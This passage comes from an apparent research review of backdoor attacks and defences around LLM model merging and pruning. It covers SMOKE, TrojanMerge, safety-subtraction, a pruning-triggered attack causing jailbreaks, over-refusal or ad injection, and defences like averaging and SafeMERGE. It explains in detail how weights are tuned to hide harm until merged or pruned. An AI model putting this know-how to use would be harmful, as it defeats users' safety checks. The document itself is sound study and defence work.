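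The attack's strength also depends on how the merge is scaled. Li and colleagues multiply the weighted sum by a further factor, so in an equal merge of two models, a factor of 1 gives each a coefficient of 0.5. The attack had little effect at factors of 0.4 or below (coefficients of 0.2 or below) and became much stronger near 0.6 (a coefficient of 0.3). Users commonly give each model a coefficient of 0.3, which is about where the attack becomes much stronger.

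DARE can disturb the cancellation because it deletes entries from each task vector independently. If it deletes 80% of them, both offsetting changes survive at only 4% of positions, while one survives without the other at 32%. At that setting, Llama 3's harmful rate fell to 14.2%, but Mistral's stayed above 63%. Cancellation explains the TIES results less well. Where two changes have opposite signs, TIES discards one instead of letting them cancel, yet the attack still succeeded on 66% to 88% of requests. Cancellation is probably only part of how the attack works in a real model.

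### Would anyone merge all of the attacker's models?

MergeBackdoor and TrojanMerge both work only if the victim merges models that the attacker made to be merged with each other. If two of the 3,027 fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct counted earlier were such a pair, a user who picked two at random would have about a 1 in 4.6 million chance of choosing them.

An attacker could influence which models people merge by advertising a maths model and a coding model as companions, uploading them under two names, or publishing a merging recipe that uses both. This is plausible because people often copy merging recipes that have worked for others. The victim would then be trusting the attacker's recommendation as well as the files.

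Someone with that much influence could also persuade people to download a finished harmful model. Splitting the attack is worthwhile mainly when a platform checks every upload but nobody checks the merged result. In that case, MergeBackdoor has an advantage over TrojanMerge because its backdoor needs a trigger. TrojanMerge makes the merged model harmful for everybody, so a few ordinary safety questions would probably expose it. Wang and colleagues recommend checking the merged model as a defence against their own attack.

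### SMOKE: one model near the edge of safe behaviour

SMOKE, an attack by Chen and colleagues, needs only one malicious model. The attacker hides a backdoor in a model and advertises it as especially safe. This gives users a good reason to include it if they want their merged model to refuse harmful requests more reliably.

The merged weights are the attacker's weights plus a shift, ν, which covers everything else that the merge does. If Task Arithmetic merges two models with the same coefficient λ, the shift is

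ν = λτ(partner) − (1 − λ)τ(attacker)

When the coefficient is 1, merging shifts the attacker's model by the partner's task vector. A smaller coefficient also removes some of the attacker's own changes.

Chen and colleagues picture every possible setting of the weights as a point in space. The safe region contains the points at which the model refuses harmful requests that include the trigger. SMOKE places the attacker's model just inside the boundary of this region, so that merging moves it outside. If the boundary is at 1 on the number line, a model at 0.95 is safe, but a shift of 0.2 takes it to 1.15, which is outside the safe region. The same shift would take a model at 0.3 only to 0.5, still well inside.

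A real model can move in billions of directions, not just the two on a number line. Merging it with a partner might move it away from the boundary or along it. It is hard to find a starting position from which merging with most of the likely partners would move the model across the boundary into harmful behavior.

### What the theorem proves

Chen and colleagues support this picture with a theorem. They assume that the loss measured against a refusal changes smoothly with the weights and that unsafe weights exist. They also assume that, at some boundary point θ_b, at least one possible merging shift ν points outwards, so that the loss starts to rise in that direction. No shift may be longer than a fixed distance ρ. They draw two conclusions:

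- **Existence.** A model at θ_b − δν, for some small δ, is safe alone. After merging it is at θ_b + (1 − δ)ν, which is unsafe.
- **Location.** Any model that becomes unsafe in this way lies within a distance ρ of the boundary.

The location result is sound, because a straight path from a safe point to an unsafe one has to cross the boundary. But it doesn't show the model must be very close to that boundary. If merging can move the weights a long way, ρ is large and the result rules out very little.

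The existence proof has a gap. An outward slope at the boundary shows that the model becomes unsafe just beyond it, but the merge takes almost the whole step ν. The loss could rise and then fall again over that distance, leaving the merged model safe. The argument works for a short enough step in the same direction, but that step may be much shorter than the shift in a real merge.

The theorem also covers only requests with the trigger. It doesn't prove that the merged model still refuses without the trigger or remains useful. Most importantly for an attacker, it covers one suitable shift, not the many that merging with unknown models might cause.

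A second theorem covers merges with unknown partners. It bounds the average loss over new merges, given that the attack worked on enough simulated ones. It assumes that the shifts have a simple, low-rank form and that real partners resist the backdoor no more than the simulated ones do. The bound also contains unspecified constants, so it can't predict a success rate, and only experiments can show how well SMOKE works.

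### How SMOKE finds such a position

Like RogueMerge, SMOKE simulates merges during training and prepares for unfavorable ones. At each step, it generates a random shift and adjusts it to suppress the backdoor as much as possible. It then changes the attacker's model so that the model itself always refuses harmful requests, while the simulated merge complies with them only when the trigger is present. Without the search for difficult shifts, the backdoor succeeded on at most 12.5% of triggered requests after merging Llama with two partners.

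Other changes to the weights provide some evidence that the model is near a boundary. When Chen and colleagues rounded the Llama attack model's weights to 8 bits, it complied with 91.7% of triggered requests and 72.5% of untriggered ones, up from 0% for both. Light fine-tuning on 1,000 examples hardly changed the Llama model. By contrast, extra safety training of the Qwen attack model raised its compliance with triggered requests from 0% to 95.8%. The hidden behaviour can therefore appear without a merge. Many users round a model's weights to save memory, which could reveal the attack.

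### Results with honest partners

The main tests used Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-3.5-9B. The models in each merge shared a base, as standard merging requires. Qwen's partners were third-party models from Hugging Face. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests answered after merging with one partner using Task Arithmetic with a coefficient of 1. In the comparison merge, the original model replaces the attacker's.

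| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's model alone, with trigger | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Comparison merge, with trigger | 6.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacked merge, no trigger | 10.8 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Attacked merge, with trigger | 92.5 | 86.7 | 95.8 |
| Attacked merge, with trigger, stricter judge | 79.2 | 72.5 | 83.3 |

The attacker's models also refused every request without the trigger. TIES and DARE gave similar results, and so did merges with two partners. A detector designed for this kind of backdoor missed it in the attacker's models but found it after merging.

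These rates come from 120 requests that Chen and colleagues held out of training, so each answer changes a rate by 0.8 points, and the sampling error is roughly ±4 to 6 points. All rows except the last use a keyword judge. The last uses GPT-5.4, a stricter judge that required the answer to contain detailed harmful content. Success rates under GPT-5.4 are 12 to 14 points lower in this table, but still far above those of the comparison merge.

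The comparison merge isn't ideal because it replaces the attacker's model with the original model, whose task vector is zero, so it adds nothing to the partner. A benign model with extra safety training would be a fairer substitute, because researchers could also see how ordinary safety training affects the merge.

Chen and colleagues compared SMOKE with an adapted version of Merge Hijacking. They changed its target from a fixed word to harmful answers, then used a short round of safety training to hide the backdoor before the merge. This worked poorly as a way to make a backdoor that activates only after merging. On Llama, the backdoor still worked on 48.3% of triggered requests before merging, on 46.7% after merging with one partner, and on 5% after merging with two under Task Arithmetic.

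SMOKE's attack is harder to hide in the merged Llama than in the merged Qwen. After merging with two partners, Llama complied with up to 17.5% of requests without the trigger, compared with 2.5% for the comparison merge. The keyword judge can miss harm. When Gemma was merged using TIES, its compliance rate without the trigger was only 4.2% according to the keyword judge, but 33.3% according to GPT-5.4. Many of the answers the keyword judge missed may have included a stock refusal and then complied anyway.

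On HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, the keyword judge put the merged Llama's untriggered rate at about 30%. A merge of only benign models may be no safer, so this rate is not clear evidence of an attack. When an LLM judged the answers on HarmBench, a merge of coding and multilingual models was safe on 73.8% of requests. Adding SMOKE's model raised this to 83.3%. A user who included the model to improve safety would conclude that it had worked. They would also see the coding score fall from 78.3% to 71.6%, but might accept that in exchange for safer answers.

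### The effect of coefficients and extra partners

SMOKE works over a wider range of coefficients than TrojanMerge. With one partner on Qwen, the triggered rate stayed between 91.7% and 95.8% for coefficients from 0.4 to 1.4. The table gives the rates, in percent, as more models joined the merge. The first set of results comes from simple averaging, and the second from adding every task vector in full.

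| Models, including the attacker's | Coefficient when averaging | Averaging, with trigger | Coefficient 1, with trigger | Coefficient 1, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 91.7 | 95.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 87.5 | 95.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 16.7 | 95.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 4.2 | 95.0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0 | 95.0 | 24.2 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0 | 93.3 | 92.5 |

The attack fails when a user averages four or more models. At a coefficient of 0.25, the merge shrinks the attacker's changes by three quarters, which weakens the backdoor as it would an ordinary one. Chen and colleagues suggest that an attacker could amplify the relevant weights to compensate, but they didn't test this.

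With a coefficient of 1, the backdoor survives, but the merged model's safety alignment begins to weaken once six models are merged. The seven-model merge complied almost as often without the trigger as with it. Chen and colleagues attribute this to interference between the task vectors. They don't report the same merge without the attacker's model, so it's unclear how much SMOKE contributed.

Chen and colleagues argue that a coefficient of 1 is realistic because developers often add one new model at a time to an existing merge. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* also used 1 for Task Arithmetic, but its coefficient for TIES was lower than any in the SMOKE tests.

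## How merging affects safety when nobody has planned an attack on it

Merging can weaken refusals without any attacker, especially if one of the models was already unsafe. Hammoud and colleagues raised the problem in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024). *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) summarises that paper as finding that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can make the result less safe.

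That finding doesn't show what happens when every model in the merge refuses harmful requests. The attack studies provide some evidence, because they included merges of untampered models for comparison. In the TrojanMerge study, for example, merging the untampered models had little effect on how often they answered harmful requests.

### Merges of aligned chat models

*A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (Zhe, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested such merges more directly. The researchers took six safety-aligned chat models, including two sizes of Llama 2, and fine-tuned each one separately on five ordinary datasets covering general instructions, programming and school maths. For each chat model, they then used Task Arithmetic to merge all ten possible pairs of the five fine-tuned versions. The merged models from all six chat models complied with 0% of plain harmful requests. Each set of ten merges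 reuses the same five fine-tuned models, so the merges are less varied than ten independent ones would be.

The choice of base model probably explains much of this result. The merged model starts with all of the chat model's weights, which carry its safety alignment, and adds only a fraction of the later changes.

Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal strength is above 1. The chat model has a strength of 2, and fine-tuning on an ordinary task takes away 0.4, so each fine-tuned model has 1.6. Merging two of them with a coefficient of 0.3 takes away only 0.24, so the merged model has a strength of 1.76, more than either fine-tuned model. With a coefficient of 1, merging two models still leaves a strength of 1.2, but merging three leaves only 0.8, so the merged model stops refusing.

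If the base model has no safety alignment, however, the aligned model's task vector contains the refusal behavior, so giving that vector a low coefficient weakens refusals.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) measured this dilution by mixing the instruction-trained and base versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B in different proportions. Safety scores on ToxiGen, the test of toxic language, fell as the base model's share grew, and levelled off around the base models' scores of roughly 43% to 60%. Scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, hardly changed.

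The study argues that these merges add no new risk, because the base model is already public and a merge is "inherently at least as safe" as the base model alone. Someone looking for harmful text could use the base model directly, but a user who merges the two models may expect to keep the refusals of the instruction-trained one. Rombos-LLM-V2.5-Qwen-7b, described earlier, is a merge of this type. The safety claim also doesn't hold for merging in general, since Li and colleagues deliberately made pairs of models that were much more harmful merged than separately.

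### Strong and weak safety training

Choudhary and colleagues tested merging two models that had learned different responses to harmful requests. They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a chat model with 1 billion parameters, to refuse jailbreak prompts, using about 262,000 examples. They trained another copy on about 9,000 examples to rate the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-step scale. They then merged the two copies with equal weights using four methods. All figures in the table are percentages.

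| Model | Jailbreak prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered | Harm graded correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 28.7 | 92.9 | 0.3 |
| Trained to refuse | 88.0 | 73.8 | 0.8 |
| Trained to grade | 0.8 | 100 | 77.0 |
| Merged | 81.1–85.3 | 72.9–81.0 | 0.6–12.9 |
| Trained to refuse, 9,000 examples | 77.0 | 69.1 | 0.4 |
| Merged, 9,000 examples each | 29.2–69.2 | 79.1–92.4 | 0.4–20.0 |

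In the main test, the merged models kept most of the refusals and lost nearly all of the ability to grade harm. The task vectors for refusing and for grading harm were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so they did not simply cancel out. But the refusal vector was four to five times as long in every layer. This difference in length matters particularly for TIES, which keeps the largest changes. Where the two vectors pushed a weight in opposite directions, the refusal vector's direction prevailed 73.5% of the time.

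Reducing the refusal training to 9,000 examples made the refusals much easier to lose in a merge. Before merging, the refusal model still refused 77% of jailbreak prompts. Simple averaging reduced this to 58.8%, and a combination of DARE and TIES reduced it to 29.2%, about the same as the original Gemma without extra safety training. Merging can therefore erode weak refusals, just as it erodes an ordinary backdoor.

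Choudhary and colleagues take this as support for their explanation based on the size of the task vectors. They acknowledge that the smaller dataset also produced a model that refused less often before merging, so the test doesn't separate the two effects. The grading model is also an unusual example of an unsafe partner, because it had learned to reply with a grade, which doesn't count as a refusal but gives no harmful help. The study covers only one small model and one pair of tasks, so it can't show how often merged models lose refusals in practice.

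These studies also use different prompts, and the same merged model can look safe in one test and unsafe in another. Zhe and colleagues' figure of 0% is for plain requests, which are the easiest for a model to recognise as harmful. In the RogueMerge tests, a model merged without an attacker resisted simple harmful requests much better than prompts from other sources, including tricks used by real users.

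Counting refusals can also miss smaller failures. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes ordinary merges that produced borderline answers. A toxicity classifier would not flag these answers, even though other measurements showed the model drifting from its safety-trained parent. The study proposes a merging method that limits this drift.

### Subtracting safety

Someone who has both an aligned and an unaligned version of a model can subtract the unaligned weights from the aligned ones to get a safety vector. Subtracting this vector from the aligned model restores the unaligned one. This achieves little if both versions are already public, but somebody could also subtract the vector from a different model fine-tuned from the aligned version, to weaken its refusals while trying to keep its new skills. The result might be less useful, because the difference between a chat model and its base also reflects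 the training that taught it to hold a conversation. Defenders can use subtraction too. RESTA, one of the methods that *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) compares with its own, subtracts the task vector of an unsafe model to make a fine-tuned model safer.

### Diluting a backdoor by merging

Merging weakens ordinary backdoors, so a user can deliberately merge a suspicious model with others to weaken any backdoor it contains. *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) proposes averaging the suspicious model's weights with those of other models made for the same task. The user doesn't need the training data or any knowledge of the trigger.

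The main tests used BERT, a small text classifier, to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. Five separate models each had a planted backdoor with a different type of trigger, which made the model call a review negative. The table gives the percentage of positive reviews with the trigger that each model called negative.

| Trigger | Backdoored model | Averaged with one clean model | All five backdoored models averaged | All five and a clean model averaged | Clean model alone |
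|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100 | 59.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| Added sentence | 100 | 34.7 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Sentence structure | 95.7 | 38.5 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| Synonyms | 97.9 | 66.1 | 37.2 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
| Words linked to one label | 81.5 | 58.0 | 48.6 | 47.5 | 41.4 |

Even a clean model makes mistakes on these reviews, so the last column is roughly the best result a defence can achieve. Averaging with one clean model left most of the backdoors fairly strong. Averaging five backdoored models worked much better, even though none was clean, because each backdoor was in only one of them. If all five had shared a backdoor, averaging would have had much less effect. Accuracy on ordinary reviews was 92.9% after the full merge, slightly higher than the backdoored models' average of 92.4%.

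The method also worked on LLMs. One backdoor made a model produce a fixed text on 98.5% of inputs with the trigger, and averaging the model with a clean one reduced this to 2%. The merged model's mean score on four general benchmarks was 58.7%, compared with 61.9% for the clean model and 54.4% for the backdoored one. A user who already has a clean model for the same job would therefore do better to use it unmerged. Averaging is more useful to someone who has several models and doesn't know which to trust.

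The defence is weaker if the backdoored model had more training than its partner. In one test, the attack still succeeded 67.3% of the time after averaging a backdoored model trained for nine rounds with a clean model trained for three. The defence also depends on which clean models are used. Averaging with one clean model trained on a different set of film reviews left the rare-word backdoor with a 99.5% success rate. Adding two more clean models, trained on business and product reviews, reduced the rate to 13.1%.

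### Restoring refusals after fine-tuning

Merging can also repair safety alignment that fine-tuning has damaged. The simplest approach is to merge the fine-tuned model with its pre-fine-tuning version, which shrinks every change fine-tuning made. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that this reduces the loss of safety and improves performance on the new task, without extra safety data.

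SafeMERGE repairs only the layers that appear to need it. The user fine-tunes one adapter on the new task and another on a small set of harmful requests paired with safe answers. For each layer, SafeMERGE subtracts the weights of an unaligned model from those of an aligned one to get a safety matrix, V. It then calculates

ρ = cos(ΔW, CΔW), where C = VVᵀ/‖V‖

ΔW is the change fine-tuning made to the layer, and C keeps mainly the part that lies along the directions in V. If ρ is below a chosen threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, SafeMERGE merges that layer with the same layer of the safe adapter. Otherwise it leaves the layer unchanged.

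For example, suppose V contains only the direction (1, 0) and the threshold is 0.7. If fine-tuning changed the layer by (0.6, 0.8), C maps this to (0.6, 0). The cosine between the two is 0.6, which is below the threshold, so SafeMERGE merges the layer. A change of (0.8, 0.6) gives a cosine of 0.8, so SafeMERGE leaves the layer as it is.

Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models on school maths and on medical questions. The table shows the maths results. In it, "simple merging" is a version of the before-and-after approach, and "harm" is the percentage of the models' answers to a set of harmful requests that were unsafe, according to a safety classifier.

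| Model | Maths: fine-tuned | Maths: simple merging | Maths: SafeMERGE | Harm: original | Harm: fine-tuned | Harm: simple merging | Harm: SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 27.4 | 25.9 | 27.0 | 5.0 | 27.8 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.2 | 77.1 | 78.5 | 11.3 | 28.3 | 13.5 | 8.8 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 70.1 | 69.3 | 72.9 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 17.4 | 8.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.0 | 65.7 | 78.4 | 14.2 | 22.1 | 17.7 | 10.1 |

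Fine-tuning on harmless maths problems made every model tested less safe. SafeMERGE reversed most or all of that damage with almost no loss in maths performance. Simple merging also improved safety, but it lowered Qwen 2.5's maths score by more than 11 points, which is inconsistent with the claim that simple merging improves performance.

Three of the four models ended up safer than they were before fine-tuning, probably because the safe adapter adds new safety training as well as restoring what was lost. Part of the improvement could come from refusing too much, as Choudhary and colleagues' refusal model did when it turned away a quarter of harmless prompts. SafeMERGE's main results don't include a test for over-refusal. Djuhera and colleagues also compared thresholds on at least some of the maths and harm tests used for the reported results, so a new user may get slightly worse results.

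RESTA was safer than SafeMERGE when Llama 2 was fine-tuned on medical questions, with harmful answers 5.8% of the time compared with 8.1%. But RESTA reduced the model's medical accuracy from 72.6% to 57.1%, while SafeMERGE reduced it only to 72.2%.

### When the attacker expects a merge

Arora and colleagues assume, in their defence, that the attacker who plants a backdoor doesn't expect anybody to merge the model. They also tested an attack designed to survive fine-tuning, and averaging removed that backdoor too. An attacker who prepares for merging can make the backdoor strong enough to survive being scaled down, as Zhang and colleagues did with RogueMerge. Averaging would then offer little protection, unless the user gave the suspicious model a much smaller share of the merge than the attacker had prepared for.

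SafeMERGE is meant for a user who starts from a trusted aligned model and damages its refusals by accident. Its test for unsafe layers gives a change and its exact opposite the same score, so it can't distinguish a change that strengthens safety training from one that reverses it. In the example above, (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.8, −0.6) both score 0.8. This may matter little after ordinary fine-tuning, but it makes SafeMERGE a doubtful defence against deliberate tampering, which Djuhera and colleagues' main experiments don't cover.

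Repairing a model by merging also requires the other model to be safe. Users of SafeMERGE can train that model themselves, but someone who downloads one because its publisher advertises it as especially safe could be merging in a SMOKE backdoor.

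## Models that turn harmful when they are pruned

An attacker can predict fairly accurately which weights pruning will remove, because the user applies one of a few public formulas to weights that the attacker has already set. With merging, the attacker has to guess which other models the user will add. Egashira and colleagues, who presented their attack at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, use the predictability of pruning to make models that behave well until somebody prunes them.

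### How pruning algorithms score weights

Magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT differ in how they score weights. For a weight w that multiplies a layer's j-th input, the scores are:

- Magnitude pruning: |w|
- Wanda: |w| · ‖xⱼ‖
- SparseGPT: w² / [(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹]ⱼⱼ

X holds the layer's inputs on the calibration data, with one row per token and one column per input. xⱼ is the j-th column, and ‖xⱼ‖ is its length, which is large if that input is often large. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a constant that keeps the inverse stable.

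Magnitude pruning scores each weight by its size alone. Wanda also uses the size of the input, since a small weight on a large input can affect the output more than a large weight on a small input. SparseGPT accounts for overlap between inputs as well. A weight on input j gets a lower score if other inputs carry nearly the same information, because input j is then largely redundant.

If the inputs don't overlap in this way, XᵀX is zero except on its diagonal. With λ = 0, SparseGPT's score becomes w²‖xⱼ‖², which is Wanda's score squared. Squaring positive numbers doesn't change their order, so the two methods would rank the weights identically. Real inputs do overlap, so the rankings are similar but not the same.

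The table compares the scores of four weights, assuming no overlap between inputs.

| Weight | Length of its input | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.30 | 4 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.44 |
| 0.20 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |

At 50% sparsity, magnitude pruning would remove the weights 0.20 and 0.01, while the other two methods would remove 0.50 and 0.01. The methods rank the middle weights differently, but they all rank the 0.01 weight lowest. An attacker who relies only on such tiny weights doesn't need to know which method the user will choose.

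The methods also differ in which weights they compare. Magnitude pruning ranks all the weights in a layer together. Wanda ranks each row of the matrix separately, so every output loses the same share of its weights. SparseGPT works through the matrix in blocks, typically of 128 columns. After removing weights from a block, it adjusts the remaining weights to keep the layer's output close to the original. Wanda and magnitude pruning leave the surviving weights unchanged, and this difference matters a great deal for the attack.

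### Hiding the harm behind a correction

In the attack of Egashira and colleagues, the attacker first computes Wanda scores for the original model. They then fine-tune the model on examples of the harmful behaviour, but change only weights with high scores, which pruning is likely to keep. Finally, to cancel the harm, they fine-tune the model on examples of good behaviour and change only the weights with the lowest scores, which pruning is likely to remove.

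Both rounds of training minimise the same kind of objective:

L(examples) + μ · KL(original model, changed model)

L is the loss on the examples for that round. The second term keeps the model useful by penalizing changes to its predictions on ordinary prompts. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far those predictions have moved from the original model's, and μ sets the weight of this penalty.

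An example with one output and 20 weights shows the cancellation. Suppose every input is 1, so the output is the sum of the weights and all three methods rank the weights by size. The model behaves harmfully if the output is above 0.5.

| Weights | Sum | Unpruned | 20% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five of +0.5 | +2.5 | +2.5 | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| Five of −0.3 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
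| Ten of −0.1 (the correction) | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Output | | 0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The unpruned model is safe because ten correcting weights bring its output down to 0. Pruning at 50% removes all ten and leaves an output of 1.0, which is harmful. Pruning at 20% removes only four, and the other six keep the output at 0.4, so the attack fails.

For the attack to work at 20% pruning, the whole correction must be in the lowest-scoring fifth of the weights. This is difficult with only 20 weights. Four correcting weights would have to be −0.25 each, and if the six others were close to zero, pruning would remove those first and keep the correction. The attack is much easier in a real layer. In a matrix with 16 million weights, 1% is 160,000 weights, so each needs to make only a tiny part of the correction and can stay near the bottom of the ranking.

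Egashira and colleagues therefore put the correction in 1% or 5% of the weights, depending on the type of harm. Correction training noticeably raised the scores of these weights, but most still ranked low enough to be pruned. In most settings, pruning removed more than 99% of them, even though the researchers had computed the scores before tampering with the model and had used different calibration data from the user. SparseGPT with the 2:4 pattern removed the fewest, at 91% to 94%.

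The share of the weights that an attack must correct depends on the behaviour. Correcting about 1% was enough to make a model refuse harmful requests again, but at least 5% was needed to stop a model refusing harmless ones. Egashira and colleagues suggest that restoring refusals is easier because safety alignment had already taught the model to refuse, and because a constructive answer is more complicated than a refusal.

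SparseGPT works against the attack because it adjusts the weights that survive pruning. In the example, removing the ten smallest weights moves the output from 0 to 1.0. SparseGPT would then adjust the other ten to bring the output back towards 0, in effect rebuilding the correction. In a real layer it can do this only partly, because it has to match the old outputs on many inputs at once. It also matches them only on the calibration text, and ordinary text contains few harmful requests.

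### How often the attack worked

Egashira and colleagues tested three kinds of harm. They tested jailbreaking with the 300 harmful requests mentioned earlier. For over-refusal, they asked 1,500 ordinary questions and counted how often the model refused and gave a reason. For content injection, they asked the same number of ordinary questions and counted the answers that contained the word "McDonald's". None of these behaviours needs a trigger once the user has pruned the model.

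They used magnitude pruning at 20% sparsity, and Wanda and SparseGPT at 20% and 50% sparsity and with the 2:4 pattern. They left out magnitude pruning at 50% because it damages even untampered models too badly, cutting Qwen2.5-7B's average score on five benchmarks from 71.2% to 24.6%. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for two of the five main models.

| Harm and model | Unpruned | Magnitude 20% | Wanda 20% | Wanda 2:4 | Wanda 50% | SparseGPT 20% | SparseGPT 2:4 | SparseGPT 50% |
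|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking, Qwen2.5-7B | 9.3 | 95.7 | 93.0 | 76.7 | 93.0 | 78.7 | 50.7 | 86.7 |
| Jailbreaking, Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0 | 92.3 | 93.3 | 63.7 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 19.3 | 36.0 |
| Over-refusal, Qwen2.5-7B | 1.1 | 93.9 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 98.4 | 51.3 | 40.9 | 67.8 |
| Over-refusal, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5 | 95.5 | 93.0 | 63.2 | 97.3 | 70.4 | 21.4 | 78.3 |
| Content injection, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1 | 92.2 | 75.5 | 81.9 | 99.5 | 24.9 | 34.7 | 62.1 |
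| Content injection, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1 | 94.3 | 63.5 | 83.5 | 98.8 | 9.1 | 4.7 | 34.0 |

The attack nearly always worked under magnitude pruning and Wanda at 50% sparsity, but its success under SparseGPT varied widely. In content injection, the success rate under SparseGPT never exceeded 66% on any model, and the lowest rates were 1.7% on Mistral 7B at 20% sparsity and 0.6% on Qwen2.5-32B with the 2:4 pattern. Egashira and colleagues write that success rates exceed 90% for all three algorithms, but this is true only of the best cases.

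The adjustment SparseGPT makes after removing weights is the most likely reason for its low rates. Poor prediction can't explain most of them. At 50% sparsity, SparseGPT removed 99.8% of Llama's correcting weights, yet the pruned model complied with only 36% of harmful requests. Wanda removed nearly the same share at that sparsity, and that pruned model complied with 92.3%. The adjustment is the main remaining difference between the two methods.

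Some of the jailbreaking rates are also barely higher than those of untampered models pruned in the same way. Under 2:4 SparseGPT, Llama's rate was 19.3% with the attack and 18.7% without it, so the attack had no measurable effect. But with Qwen under 50% Wanda, the attack added 71 percentage points. In the content injection tests, untampered models almost never mentioned the restaurant chain, so Llama's 4.7% is a real effect, though it amounts to about one answer in 21.

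Some pruning settings are more realistic than others. Pruning an untampered Llama with Wanda in the 2:4 pattern cut its average benchmark score from 67.3% to 22.1%, and few people would use a model that weak. At 20% sparsity, Wanda left the score almost unchanged, and the tampered Llama complied with 93.3% of harmful requests after the same pruning. The attack can therefore succeed even when pruning itself does little damage, although removing a fifth of the weights saves less memory than the 2:4 pattern does.

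Larger models weren't safer when pruned with Wanda. With no special tuning of the attack, removing 50% of the weights with Wanda made Qwen2.5-14B comply with 93.3% of harmful requests and Qwen2.5-32B with 90.7%. When SparseGPT removed 20% of the weights, however, the rate fell from 78.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model to 51.3% for the 14B model and 19.0% for the 32B model. Egashira and colleagues think an attacker could improve these results by choosing new settings for each model.

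The user's choice of calibration data also matters mainly for SparseGPT. The main tests used Wikipedia text. When Egashira and colleagues instead used Open Platypus, a collection of reasoning tasks, to prune Qwen to 50% sparsity, over-refusal fell from 67.8% to 28.3% with SparseGPT but only from 98.4% to 97.3% with Wanda. An unusual dataset doesn't always help, because school maths problems made almost no difference with either method.

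### What a user could notice before pruning

Before pruning, the tampered models perform much like the originals on general benchmarks. For the three models in the main results (Qwen, Llama and OLMo-2-7B), the average over five benchmarks changed by between −2.9 and +1.2 percentage points. The one larger loss on a single benchmark was in the jailbreaking version of Qwen, whose school maths score fell from 80.1% to 68.5%. A user who cared about maths could notice that drop. The other two tampered versions of Qwen did slightly better at maths than the original, so the attack doesn't inevitably cause this damage.

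A safety test before pruning could even lead users to choose a tampered model over the original. Before pruning, the original Mistral complied with 43.7% of harmful requests and the tampered version with only 6.7%, because the final round of tampering trains the model further to refuse this type of request. After pruning with Wanda at 50% sparsity, the tampered version complied with 91.7%.

The tampered models didn't just refuse everything. Llama's refusal rate on harmless questions rose from 0.5% to 3.9%, and Qwen's from 0.4% to 1.2%.

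The harm is easy to find after pruning because it doesn't depend on a trigger. The first few users of an over-refusing model would notice that it was broken, so over-refusal is more useful for sabotage than for a covert attack. Jailbreaking could go unnoticed for longer because most people never ask for anything harmful, but a short safety test of the pruned model would reveal it.

### Repairing a pruned model

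Egashira and colleagues tried several defences against the jailbreaking version of the attack. One was to calibrate the pruning with harmful requests and refusals instead of ordinary text. Another was to restore the correcting weights after pruning, which lowers sparsity from 50% to 45%. They did this once with the exact weights the attacker had used for the correction, and once with the user's best guess, the 5% of weights with the lowest scores in the tampered model. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the pruned models answered.

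| Model and method, 50% sparsity | No defence | Refusals as calibration data | Known correction restored | Guessed correction restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, SparseGPT | 86.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 34.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Wanda | 93.0 | 90.3 | 14.0 | 75.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SparseGPT | 36.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Wanda | 92.3 | 93.3 | 1.3 | 35.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B, SparseGPT | 89.3 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 54.7 |
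| OLMo-2-7B, Wanda | 80.7 | 86.7 | 5.0 | 71.0 |

Calibrating with refusals nearly eliminated the attack under SparseGPT but had almost no effect under Wanda. Judging by their formulas, this is probably because the two methods use calibration data differently. Wanda uses it only to choose which weights to remove, and the correcting weights are so small that it removes them regardless of the data. SparseGPT also uses the data to adjust the remaining weights, so calibrating with refusals of harmful requests preserves the refusal behaviour that pruning would otherwise destroy.

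This defence lowered the average benchmark score by 3 to 4 percentage points under SparseGPT. It may also be somewhat less effective in practice, because the refusals came from the same dataset that the attacker had used for the correction. It is specific to jailbreaking, since examples of refusals would hardly help against a model that refuses too much or advertises hamburgers.

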